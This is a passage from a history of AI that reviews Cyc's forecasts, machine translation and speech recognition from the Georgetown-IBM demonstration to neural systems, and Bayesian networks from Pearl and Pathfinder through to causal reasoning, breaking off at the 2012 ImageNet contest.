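Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc would need also kept rising. Lenat's 1986 figure was at least 250,000 rules. Later figures were a million axioms, then about 10 million facts, and in 2001 he expected Cyc to match a typical person at 100 million assertions. These units are not quite the same, and Lenat called the exact count "a red herring". Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, for example, and a single rule that people in one occupation rarely work in another replaced about a million separate statements. That is a good reason not to judge Cyc by its size, but Lenat's own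 forecasts relied on size, and his group never published a test showing that Cyc became more capable as it grew. Researchers later measured how the capability of neural networks grows with size, and called these relationships scaling laws.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. An obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, says that building Cyc took more than 2,000 person-years and 25 million rules. mjtsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the writer Yuxi Liu's higher estimate of about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million.

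These totals allow a rough check on whether Cyc ever learned to read by itself. By 1995 Lenat's group had spent about 100 person-years and written about a million axioms, or 10,000 per person-year. If the obituary's figures are right, the next 1,900 person-years produced about 24 million more, or 12,600 per person-year. Liu's estimate gives about 15,300. The comparison is imperfect, because the later staff also worked for customers and wrote software. But if Cyc had learned to read by itself, each person-year should have yielded many times as many axioms as before, and the yield rose by only about a quarter to a half.

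In 2006 a system that combined Cyc with several methods of analysing English produced correct statements only about half the time. Reasoning also became harder as Cyc grew. Its general method for drawing conclusions was so slow that the staff added special methods for particular kinds of question. Cyc had two ways of representing and reasoning about knowledge in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the staff switched off the general method. The general problem solvers of the 1960s had met the same difficulty, and Cyc's vast store of common sense did not remove it.

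An observer could have seen much of this by 1995. Cyc had reached its million axioms and its mid-1990s target date, but people were still entering the knowledge by hand, so Lenat pushed the date back.

### Customers and critics

Lenat moved Cyc into a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. About half of the company's revenue in its first ten years came from the US government, much of it for defence and intelligence work. One product was a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks that analysts could question in English. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find groups of heart patients for research. A doctor typed a request such as "aortic valve replacement patients", Cyc offered possible interpretations, and the doctor picked the right ones. Banks, an oil company and a drug maker were also customers.

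These are useful jobs, but other companies did similar work with ordinary databases and expert systems. It is difficult to tell how much Cyc's common sense contributed. Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's questions were in the system before the project began. That would be good evidence for his approach if outsiders could check it. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, remembered programmers building answers by hand to meet deadlines.

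Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who sympathised with Lenat's aims, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc and that even examples of its common-sense reasoning were scarce. An article in Communications of the ACM concludes that Cyc mostly exposed the limits of symbolic AI. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), called it a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. We can't confidently judge Cycorp's products because the company was so secretive. But secrecy doesn't excuse the missed forecasts, because Cycorp would have struggled to hide a system that could read and learn by itself, and could have made a lot of money by showing it.

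Cyc still has defenders. Senator considers it perhaps the most significant attempt of its time to record knowledge systematically. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus argued that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", even if not with Cyc. Cycorp also outlived nearly all the expert-systems companies of the 1980s.

Lenat was right that reading takes a lot of background knowledge, but wrong that people had to write it down first. Language models now interpret sentences like the ones about the pen and the box, having learned to from the statistical patterns in text that Lenat had dismissed. In his last paper, written with Marcus, he acknowledged that ChatGPT often understood English better than Cyc did. He hoped that such models could translate text into Cyc's logical language, so that Cyc could finally learn by reading.

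## Statistical speech recognition and machine translation

Lenat dismissed statistics about which words occur together, but by the time he began Cyc, researchers at IBM were already using such statistics to transcribe speech, and they later used them to translate. In the 1950s, researchers had set out to turn natural speech into text and to translate general text well enough that nobody would have to correct it. Researchers tried hand-written rules first, then statistics, and finally neural networks.

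### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. One translation was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who had arranged it with IBM, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating several languages in important fields.

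*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains that the program had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings and just six rules. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle". One rule made the computer choose "angle" if the next ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule translated *-a* as "of" and moved it in front of the noun, which gave "of angle".

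The rules could use only neighbouring words and endings, and no Russian word had more than two translations. The sentences, a little over 60, included no questions or negatives. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns. The 20 or so on other subjects impressed reporters most, but the team had written dictionary entries for them specifically for the demonstration. When Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the program's coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract money, which he did.

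### What ALPAC measured

Ten years later the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The work's sponsors, including the Central Intelligence Agency, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes the original goal as English that was "accurate, readable, and ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". The committee found that no one had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

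The committee printed samples from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. In one, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". In another, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" can also mean "cage" and "fabric". A third system avoided such mistakes by listing several alternatives and leaving the reader to choose.

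In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing helped but removed the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation. When the committee had some machine output edited, the editing took as long as translating from scratch.

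Hutchins objects that ALPAC unfairly compared these systems with the 1954 demonstration, whose sentences were easier to read because the team had chosen them to suit the program. The objection is fair, but the reading tests and the costs don't depend on that comparison. ALPAC's economic argument depended more on the conditions of its time. The committee saw no need for machine translation partly because the government's employment service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. It considered what government agencies would pay for, but not what people might do with instant translation if it cost almost nothing.

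The committee thought it wise to continue some of the research "in the name of science", and its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. But Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine-translation research, and American sponsors largely stopped funding it.

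ALPAC also found a more modest use of computers that already worked. In Luxembourg, translators at the European Coal and Steel Community underlined difficult terms, and a computer searched earlier translations for the sentences that matched most closely. Translation memory software, which professional translators still use, is based on this idea.

### ARPA's targets for speech

ARPA's first large speech programme had much clearer targets. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971.

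By 1976 the systems were supposed to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. They could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. A sentence counted as understood if the system extracted the right request, even if it got a word wrong. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, compare the four systems that reached the final tests:

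| System | Average number of words possible at each point | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 or 46, depending on the grammar | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, clearly met the targets. It also had one of the easier tasks, since its grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point, while HWIM's allowed 196. Comparing Harpy with Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, is fairer because the two systems were tested on the same sentences.

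Hearsay-II followed the symbolic approach. Separate programs for sounds, words and grammar posted hypotheses in a shared store, called a blackboard, and each could build on the others' hypotheses. Harpy's designers instead combined knowledge of all three in advance into one huge network, in which each path was the sequence of sounds in a permitted sentence. As the speech came in, Harpy kept only the best path so far and those that matched nearly as well.

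Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, considered the result a rare AI forecast that came true "on time and within budget". But he also reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* how much Harpy depended on favourable conditions. It got 2% of spoken digits wrong when it had to recognise only digits. The error rate rose to 7% with a single set of sound patterns for 20 speakers, half of them new to the system, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

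ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, did not fund the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned. Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and some of the agency's managers thought the programme had failed. It had met its written targets, but those were far below what Roberts had wanted.

Harpy owed much to Dragon, an earlier and less celebrated Carnegie Mellon program that treated speech purely as a probability problem. James Baker, a graduate student, demonstrated it in 1974. Across a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for the first version of Hearsay, but it was five to ten times slower. Baker and his wife Janet, who worked with him, joined IBM the following year.

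### The most probable words

At IBM, Fred Jelinek led a group that had also turned to statistics. The group programmed the computer to find the most probable words given the recorded sound, and did not try to make it understand speech. Jelinek later joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. IBM wanted new uses for its mainframe computers and did not think of the work as AI.

That probability is hard to estimate directly, but a standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, splits it into two easier parts:

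best words = the words that maximise P(audio | words) × P(words)

The acoustic model estimates P(audio | words), the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The language model estimates P(words), the probability that anyone would say those words at all. The full theorem also divides by the probability of the sound itself, but that is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one the system chooses.

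Suppose a speaker says something that could be "recognise speech" or "wreck a nice beach", and the sound slightly favours the beach:

| Candidate | P(audio \| words) | P(words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck a nice beach | 0.012 | 0.000001 | 0.000000012 |
| Recognise speech | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The second product is about 83 times the first, so the system prints "recognise speech". It needs only enough text to estimate that this phrase is much more common than the other, not any information about beaches.

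The simplest way to get such estimates is to count. If "recognise" appears 2,000 times in a collection of text and "speech" comes next 100 times, the estimated probability of "speech" after "recognise" is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%. Multiplying these probabilities together gives a probability for a whole sentence. Using the previous two words instead of one gives better predictions but needs far more text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion sequences of three words, so most will never appear in any collection. The system has to give unseen sequences a small probability, or it could never recognise a sentence that contains one.

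Large collections of text were hard to find before the web. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM's best source was a set of documents totaling 100 million words, which the company had put into machine-readable form while defending itself against antitrust cases.

### Hidden Markov models

Nobody says a word exactly the same way twice, so the acoustic model has to allow for variation. Jelinek's group and Baker both used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of states, each standing for a sound or part of one. For every short slice of the recording, typically a hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next. Each state has its own probabilities of producing different sounds. The model is "hidden" because the recording contains only the sounds, so the computer has to infer the states. "Markov" means that the probability of the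 next state depends only on the current one.

Take the word "no", with one state for *n* and one for *o*. Suppose that after each slice there is a 50% chance of moving from *n* to *o*. Once in *o*, there is a 50% chance of staying there for another slice; otherwise the word ends. The *n* state produces a nasal sound 80% of the time and a vowel 20% of the time. The *o* state produces a vowel 90% of the time and a nasal sound 10% of the time. The recording has three slices: nasal, nasal, vowel. If the word starts in *n* and the last slice comes from *o*, there are two possible paths:

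- *n, n, o*: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144
- *n, o, o*: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.018

The total, 0.162, is the model's probability of producing these three sounds if the speaker said "no". (This leaves out the chance that the word then ends, to keep the sum short.) If the speaker draws out the vowel, the model stays in the *o* state for longer, so the same model works for fast and slow speech.

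A computer can also learn all these probabilities from recordings and their transcripts. It starts with rough values, calculates which state probably produced each slice, and uses the results to improve the values. It repeats this until the values barely change. Nobody has to mark where one sound ends and the next begins or write pronunciation rules. This removed much of the manual work that had held back rule-based systems, though people still had to choose the states and decide which features of the sound to measure.

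Linguists correctly objected that no human language is a Markov process. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, reply that a Markov model is only an approximation, not a claim about language itself. If something earlier in a sentence matters, the designer can add states to keep track of it.

By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Faster computers gradually solved that problem. DARPA also resumed large-scale funding in 1984, this time with tests that its managers and the researchers had agreed on in advance. Annual comparisons on shared recordings quickly spread the methods that worked best.

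### The same formula for translation

In the late 1980s IBM's group applied its formula to translation. To translate a French sentence, the computer looks for:

best English = the English that maximises P(French | English) × P(English)

The first part, the translation model, runs backwards, from English to French, even though the program translates from French. This lets the two models handle separate tasks. The translation model scores how well the English accounts for the French words, and the language model scores how likely people would be to write that English. The translation model can therefore be quite crude about word order.

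The group trained it on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. These show which sentences correspond but not which words do. Suppose there are only two pairs: "la maison" with "the house", and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first the computer treats every possible match within a pair as equally likely. When it counts the matches, "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, while "maison" and "fleur" each do so only once. It therefore estimates that "the" produces "la" half the time, and each of the other two a quarter of the time. "House" appears in only one pair, so its estimates are half for "la" and half for "maison". On the next pass, "house" is twice as likely as "the" to be the source of "maison", so it gets two-thirds of the credit for that word. After many passes over millions of words, the computer has a usable dictionary with probabilities, without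 anyone having written the entries.

Specialists had estimated the probabilities used in expert systems, and they would often do the same for later Bayesian networks. The probabilities in IBM's models came from text and recordings, so more data could improve the models without more work by experts. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on language processing.

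### Dictation, telephones and the web

The Bakers had left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was too slow in bringing simple products to market, and they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Dragon's 1990 dictation program made users pause between words. In July 1997 it released NaturallySpeaking, which accepted continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM followed in August with ViaVoice, and the two companies together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. In 1976 Reddy had predicted a $20,000 system for continuous speech within ten years. Continuous dictation products took about twice that long to arrive, but they cost far less.

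Huang and colleagues credit Dragon's success mainly to simpler algorithms that worked well on ordinary desktop computers, not to a lower error rate. NaturallySpeaking was still on sale 15 years later, so it counts as a durable use. The brokerage Charles Schwab used speech recognition to give prices for 13,000 securities by telephone. In 2011 Apple built the Siri assistant into its iPhones, with the same basic statistical approach running in data centres. Google started a free statistical translation service in 2006.

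These products worked best with careful dictation, short commands and simple sentences. Conversation was much harder, and progress on it slowed in the 2000s. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that a strong statistical system still got 27.4% of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations. They used a deep neural network to match sounds to the states of the system's hidden Markov model, and the error rate fell by about a third, to 18.5%. They kept the rest of the system, so decades of statistical work carried over. Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model as well and used a single network to turn sound into text.

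Statistical translation also improved for years, especially after researchers began translating short phrases instead of single words. But the programs still assembled sentences from fragments, and their language models used only a few words of context at a time. The programs often failed when a word's meaning or position depended on something much earlier in the sentence. A neural translator processes the whole sentence before it produces any of the translation.

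Google switched to neural translation in 2016. Its researchers asked people fluent in both languages to score translations from 0 to 6:

| Translation | Statistical system | Neural system | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The neural system closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap with human translators when translating from English to Spanish, and about three-fifths when translating from Chinese to English. The test sentences were fairly simple and the raters saw them one at a time, so the results probably overstated the quality of both systems.

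### Has speech recognition reached its goal?

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. It got 5.8% of words wrong on calls between strangers, and the professionals got 5.9% wrong. On calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%. The next year IBM tested more careful transcribers, who got 5.1% wrong on calls between strangers and 6.8% wrong on calls between friends and relatives. So Microsoft's system had matched professionals working at an ordinary standard, but more careful transcribers were still clearly better on calls between friends and relatives.

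Results since then have depended heavily on the recording. In 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen model got 1.6% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks but 10.2% on recordings of meetings, where people interrupt one another and sit at different distances from the microphone. Accuracy also varies with accent and dialect. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested systems from five large American companies and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are old, but the study shows that a good average can hide poor results for particular groups.

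Speech recognition for small languages has improved quickly. In November 2025 Meta released a system for more than 1,600 languages and reported that it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. This is still some way from professional transcription, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong, so the word error rate is usually higher than the character error rate. The system also got 10% or more of characters wrong in several hundred languages, and it doesn't cover thousands of others.

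Roberts originally wanted a system that could recognize 10,000 words spoken by anyone, and such systems now exist, at least for people who speak a major language fairly clearly. Statistical methods achieved most of this, and neural networks extended the result to ordinary conversation. The broader goal of transcribing any natural speech as well as a careful professional has not been met for noisy meetings or many of the world's languages.

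### Has machine translation reached its goal?

Comparing a system with professional translators is harder, because a text can have many good translations. In 2018 Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk re-examined a Microsoft system that was said to match people at translating Chinese news. When raters saw whole articles instead of single sentences, they preferred the human translations, partly because the system's sentences did not fit together well. Two years later Martin Popel and colleagues gave raters the surrounding text and found that their English-to-Czech system preserved the meaning of news better than a professional agency did, though the agency's translations read more fluently.

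Large language models, which learn from text in many languages at once, have since taken over much of this work. A 2024 study by Jianhao Yan and colleagues is especially relevant to ALPAC's goal because it included Russian and English texts on technology and medicine. In that study, GPT-4, a model from 2023, made about as many errors as junior professional translators and more than senior ones. Newer models are considerably stronger. Literature was harder for language models. In a 2025 study by Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, professional translators preferred the published human translation of literary passages to the best models' versions in about 94% of cases. The models tended to translate too literally.

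In 2024, Google Translate covered more than 240 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak, and quality is generally worse for languages with little translated text to learn from.

The practical goal of 1954 was to turn foreign technical writing into useful English without an editor. Neural networks have met it for the major languages, more than half a century after Dostert's deadline. General translation at the level of a senior professional is a higher standard, and the evidence does not show that computers have reached it for literature or most small languages. ALPAC was right that nothing useful was close in 1966. Victor Yngve, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the committee quoted, was right about the longer term. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers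 would have the necessary knowledge.

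## Bayesian networks

IBM's speech and translation programs got their probabilities by counting words. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to use probability on problems where an expert can name the possible causes, such as diseases or faults, but can't be sure which is present. Expert systems already handled such problems with makeshift numbers like MYCIN's certainty factors.

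### What Pearl and others promised

In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), Pearl attacked "the myth" that a respectable model of uncertain reasoning had to break some of the rules of probability. He set out to show that a computer could follow those rules and still be fast. The paper lists expert systems, speech recognition and legal reasoning as fields that use networks of uncertain rules, but makes no forecasts about them.

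Pearl's *Bayesian Networks* (1985) grew out of attempts to model how people draw conclusions from scattered evidence, and suggests that the same approach might help explain vision and reading. In *Engines of Evidence* (2016), he recalled being "absolutely sure that one day we were going to create intelligence", and thinking that decision theory was a way to do it.

Pearl seems to have hoped for as much as Herbert Simon did, but in print he promised a mathematical guarantee that the program's conclusions would be right if the expert's probabilities were. He proved this for simple networks in the 1982 paper itself and set no deadline for anything larger.

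People closer to products made less careful claims. In 1990 Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues wrote in *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology* that they expected systems like theirs to bring "a new standard in the practice of pathology". In 1996 the Los Angeles Times reported that Bill Gates had called Bayesian networks Microsoft's competitive advantage.

### From a million numbers to 160

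A program could answer any question about 20 yes-or-no variables if it stored the probability of every combination of their values. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, which leaves 1,048,575 to estimate.

A Bayesian network needs far fewer. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its "parents", usually its direct causes, and never form a circle. The expert gives the probability of each variable for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete set of answers:

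P(all the variables) = the product of P(variable | its parents)

A variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, so 20 such variables need at most 20 × 8 = 160. (The true maximum is 143, because without circles a few variables must have fewer than three parents.)

The saving comes from leaving out arrows between variables. This requires that once a variable's parents are known, its more distant causes reveal nothing more about it. If the expert leaves out an arrow that matters, the answers will be wrong. Pearl thought people were good at judging which arrows to include. Someone who hesitates to put a number on a probability can usually say at once whether one fact is relevant to another.

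### A diagnosis by hand

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a chest infection and 20% have an allergy, independently of each other, and that both conditions can cause a cough. The network has three variables, with arrows from infection and allergy to cough. With invented numbers, 1,000 patients divide up like this:

| Condition | Patients | Chance of a cough | Patients with a cough |
|---|---|---|---|
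| Neither | 720 | 5% | 36 |
| Infection only | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Allergy only | 180 | 50% | 90 |
| Both | 20 | 95% | 19 |

A patient comes in coughing. Of the 217 patients with a cough, 72 + 19 = 91 have an infection, so the probability of infection rises from 10% to 42%. A reliable test then shows that the patient has the allergy. That leaves 90 + 19 = 109 patients, of whom 19 have an infection, and the probability falls to 17%. It falls because the allergy accounts for the cough, even though the allergy doesn't prevent an infection.

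A rule with a fixed certainty factor gives a cough the same weight whatever else the doctor knows. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani give a medical example in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992). Peritonitis, an inflammation inside the abdomen, normally makes appendicitis more likely. But if there are signs that a ruptured ectopic pregnancy caused it, appendicitis becomes less likely, even though peritonitis is now more certain.

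Large networks have too many combinations of values to list, so Pearl had each variable exchange messages only with its neighbours. Each variable keeps the support from its causes separate from the support from its effects. Otherwise a suspected disease would make its symptoms seem more likely, and the program would count that as new evidence for the disease. If there is only one route between any two variables, the messages settle after a single pass and give the exact probabilities.

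### Pathfinder

Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began Pathfinder in 1983 to help general pathologists diagnose more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. Heckerman and colleagues cite a large cancer study in which specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65% of cases.

The team tried two other methods before probability. The first version of its program used logical rules, and its irrelevant questions annoyed the project's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. The second used Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival way of combining evidence, and he was satisfied with it. The team then switched to a simple probability calculation without telling him, and after several cases he exclaimed that the program had become much more accurate. A later formal study found that the simple calculation agreed with the expert more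 often than either Dempster–Shafer theory or certainty factors did.

The simple calculation assumed that once the disease is known, one feature of the tissue says nothing about another. This was often false, so the team built a network to represent the connections. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two versions on 53 cases:

| | Simple version | Network |
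|---|---|---|
| Hours to build | 48 | 85 |
| Probabilities from the expert | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Expert's average rating, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases with the same diagnosis as the expert | 47 | 50 |
| Average harm to the patient, as added risk of death per million | 340 | 16 |

The network needed 74,854 probabilities, but the team could calculate most of them from others. Much of its advantage came from better estimates. In five of the 12 cases where it did clearly better, the expert had given better probabilities because the network let him consider one narrow question at a time. The connections between observed features mattered directly in three.

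The figures for harm depend on the few cases in which a version disagreed with the expert, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A bigger weakness is that Nathwani supplied the probabilities, rated the results, set the standard for a correct diagnosis and judged how bad each mistake would be. The network reproduced Nathwani's reasoning very well, but the trial didn't measure how often Nathwani or the network was right.

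The team did not use the patient's true disease as the standard because, in an earlier study, a non-specialist had misread or missed so many features under the microscope that the difference between the two versions disappeared. No version of Pathfinder could examine the slide itself, so better reasoning was of little use when the user entered the wrong observations.

A company sold a version called Intellipath, and according to *Pathfinder*, a Stanford teaching slide, the method spread to about 20 types of tissue. Three pathologists later tried Intellipath on 57 lymph-node biopsies and got between 63% and 72% right, depending on their experience. They got at least 93% right with Professor Amadeus, a program that matched cases to diagnostic patterns without using probabilities. Professor Amadeus's developers apparently ran the comparison themselves, and they attributed its lead partly to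 errors in Intellipath's knowledge. Still, the result shows that calculating probabilities correctly did not guarantee a better product, and pathologists did not adopt Intellipath as their standard.

### Microsoft's troubleshooters, paper clip and player rankings

David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz of the Pathfinder team moved to Microsoft, where they and their colleagues applied Bayesian networks to computer problems, as in the Windows 95 troubleshooter for printing. With a few simplifying assumptions, the best plan is to rank repairs by their probability of success divided by the time they take, and try the highest first. A loose cable that has a 20% chance of being the fault and takes one minute to check scores 0.2. A faulty driver that has a 40% chance and takes ten minutes to replace scores 0.04, so the user should check the cable first.

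The Office Assistant, an animated paper clip in Office 97, came from a research prototype called Lumière. The prototype used a Bayesian network to infer what people were trying to do, and whether they would welcome help, from actions such as pausing or searching through menus. The product used Bayesian methods mainly to interpret typed questions, and much simpler rules decided when the paper clip should interrupt. Users hated the interruptions. Microsoft switched the assistant off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. Its failure is weak evidence against Bayesian networks, because Microsoft had left most of the network out of the product.

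TrueSkill, which Microsoft introduced on its Xbox Live gaming service in 2005, lasted much longer. It represents each player's skill as a best guess and an uncertainty. A new player starts with a guess of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. The ranking uses the guess minus three times the uncertainty, so a new player ranks at 0. Each result changes the guess and usually reduces the uncertainty, and surprising results change the guess most. TrueSkill calculates these updates by passing messages through a graph, much as Pearl's algorithm does, but it uses approximations.

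TrueSkill's designers tested it on games of Halo 2 and found that it predicted winners slightly better than the Elo system from chess in most types of match. In 2018 Microsoft described a successor that also uses data such as the number of opponents a player eliminated. It predicted 68% of Halo 5 matches correctly, compared with 52% for the original. TrueSkill is a durable use, though matching opponents in video games is a much narrower task than modelling the mind.

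### What stopped the networks

Pearl's guarantee of speed did not cover networks with loops, where two variables are connected by more than one route. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in general networks is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that had held back general problem solvers. One of Pearl's remedies was to fix the value of one variable in each loop, run the calculation for every combination of values, and average the results, weighted by probability. Each extra yes-or-no variable fixed this way doubles the work, so 20 of them require about a million runs.

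Approximations often worked better than the theory suggested. Pearl expected that if a program ignored the loops in a network, its messages would probably never settle. In 1993 French engineers introduced turbo codes, a very effective way to correct errors in radio signals. In 1998 Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed that the turbo decoder, which the engineers had not got from Pearl, was his algorithm running on a network with loops. 3G and 4G phones used turbo codes, and 5G phones use a related method.

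Choosing the network's structure was also difficult. The Pathfinder team spent about 35 hours with a specialist on the structure alone. Programs can also search for a structure that fits the data, but just ten variables allow about 4 billion billion possible networks. Researchers found useful shortcuts for this search, though data often fit several networks equally well.

The most serious limit was that somebody had to choose the variables. A pathologist can report whether dead tissue is absent, present or prominent, but a photograph consists of millions of pixels, and no expert can say what each one means or which others it depends on. Text posed a similar problem. Spam filters did well by treating each word as separate evidence, the same kind of simple probability calculation that Pathfinder used before its network, but this ignored word order and most of the meaning. Deep learning succeeded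 with images and text because it learned its own features.

AI researchers adopted Bayesian networks quickly. Stuart Russell, quoted in Communications of the ACM, judged that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted probability within a few years. Pearl received the 2011 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, just before deep learning took over much of the field.

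### Is deep learning only curve fitting?

By then Pearl was working on cause and effect. A barometer's needle predicts storms, but pushing the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. To predict the effect of an action, a program deletes the arrows in a causal network that lead into the variable the action sets, here the arrow from air pressure to the needle, and recalculates. Records of needle readings and storms can't show which arrows to delete, because they would look the same if the needle controlled the weather.

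This is the basis of Pearl's criticism that current AI is "just fitting a curve to data". In *Engines of Evidence* he argued that no system can use statistical data alone to reach conclusions about causes or about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. He considered this a barrier to human-like intelligence. He also disliked that users have no idea what to fix when deep learning fails.

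Adnan Darwiche, a colleague of Pearl's, largely agreed. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), he argued that neural networks had succeeded because data and computers had improved, some tasks had turned out to need only a function from inputs to outputs, and people had lowered their standards. For example, a rough translation is useful for reading a web page but not accurate enough for a spy agency. Darwiche asked whether such systems could do as well on a science test as a competent middle-school pupil. Two years later Aristo, a system based largely on neural language models, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam.

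One reply to Pearl is that his limit applies to systems that observe without acting. A program that acts and observes the results is running experiments, which reveal causes. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them, whatever its design.

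Language models can also get around Pearl's limit on learning causes from observations alone, because they learn from text whose writers already know a lot about causes. Pearl accepted this in 2023, though he thought the models could simply be repeating what people had written. The evidence at the time was mixed. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified which variable caused the other in 97% of a standard set of pairs, but it could have read about many of them. Zhijing Jin and colleagues instead described correlations between variables with names like A and B, and models did little better than guessing. In 2025 Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that newer models trained to reason step by step did much better on the same test.

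Pearl's mathematics is still correct, but it has been a poor guide to what deep learning could achieve, because deep learning systems have had access to more than passive observations. His complaint that these systems are opaque has held up better.

### Where people use these models now

Causal and probabilistic models remain common where data are scarce or someone has to justify a conclusion. Epidemiologists draw causal diagrams to decide which differences between patients they must adjust for. Forensic laboratories use Bayesian networks to identify disaster victims from relatives' DNA, because the laws of inheritance determine both the network's arrows and its probabilities. In January 2025 Google released Meridian, a free program that uses Bayesian causal methods to estimate how much each kind of advertising adds to sales.

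Researchers are also using language models to draft causal diagrams, which people then correct and test against data. Kıcıman and colleagues suggested this in 2023 as a way to reduce the work experts had always done by hand.

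## Deep learning's promises and what has been delivered

In 2012 a neural network learned to recognise objects from labelled photographs, a task for which no expert could have specified the meaning of each pixel in a Bayesian network. It performed so well that much of the field changed direction within a few years.

Deep learning is still improving, so the four questions have only provisional answers. The deadlines for several of its builders' promises have passed, but nobody knows yet where progress will stop or which method will reach the goals that deep learning misses.

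### The 2012 image contest

In the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, a program had to name the main object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that included more than 100 breeds of dog. It made an error if none of its five best guesses was right. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed, such as counts of the edges running in each direction, and got 28% and 26% of the photographs wrong.

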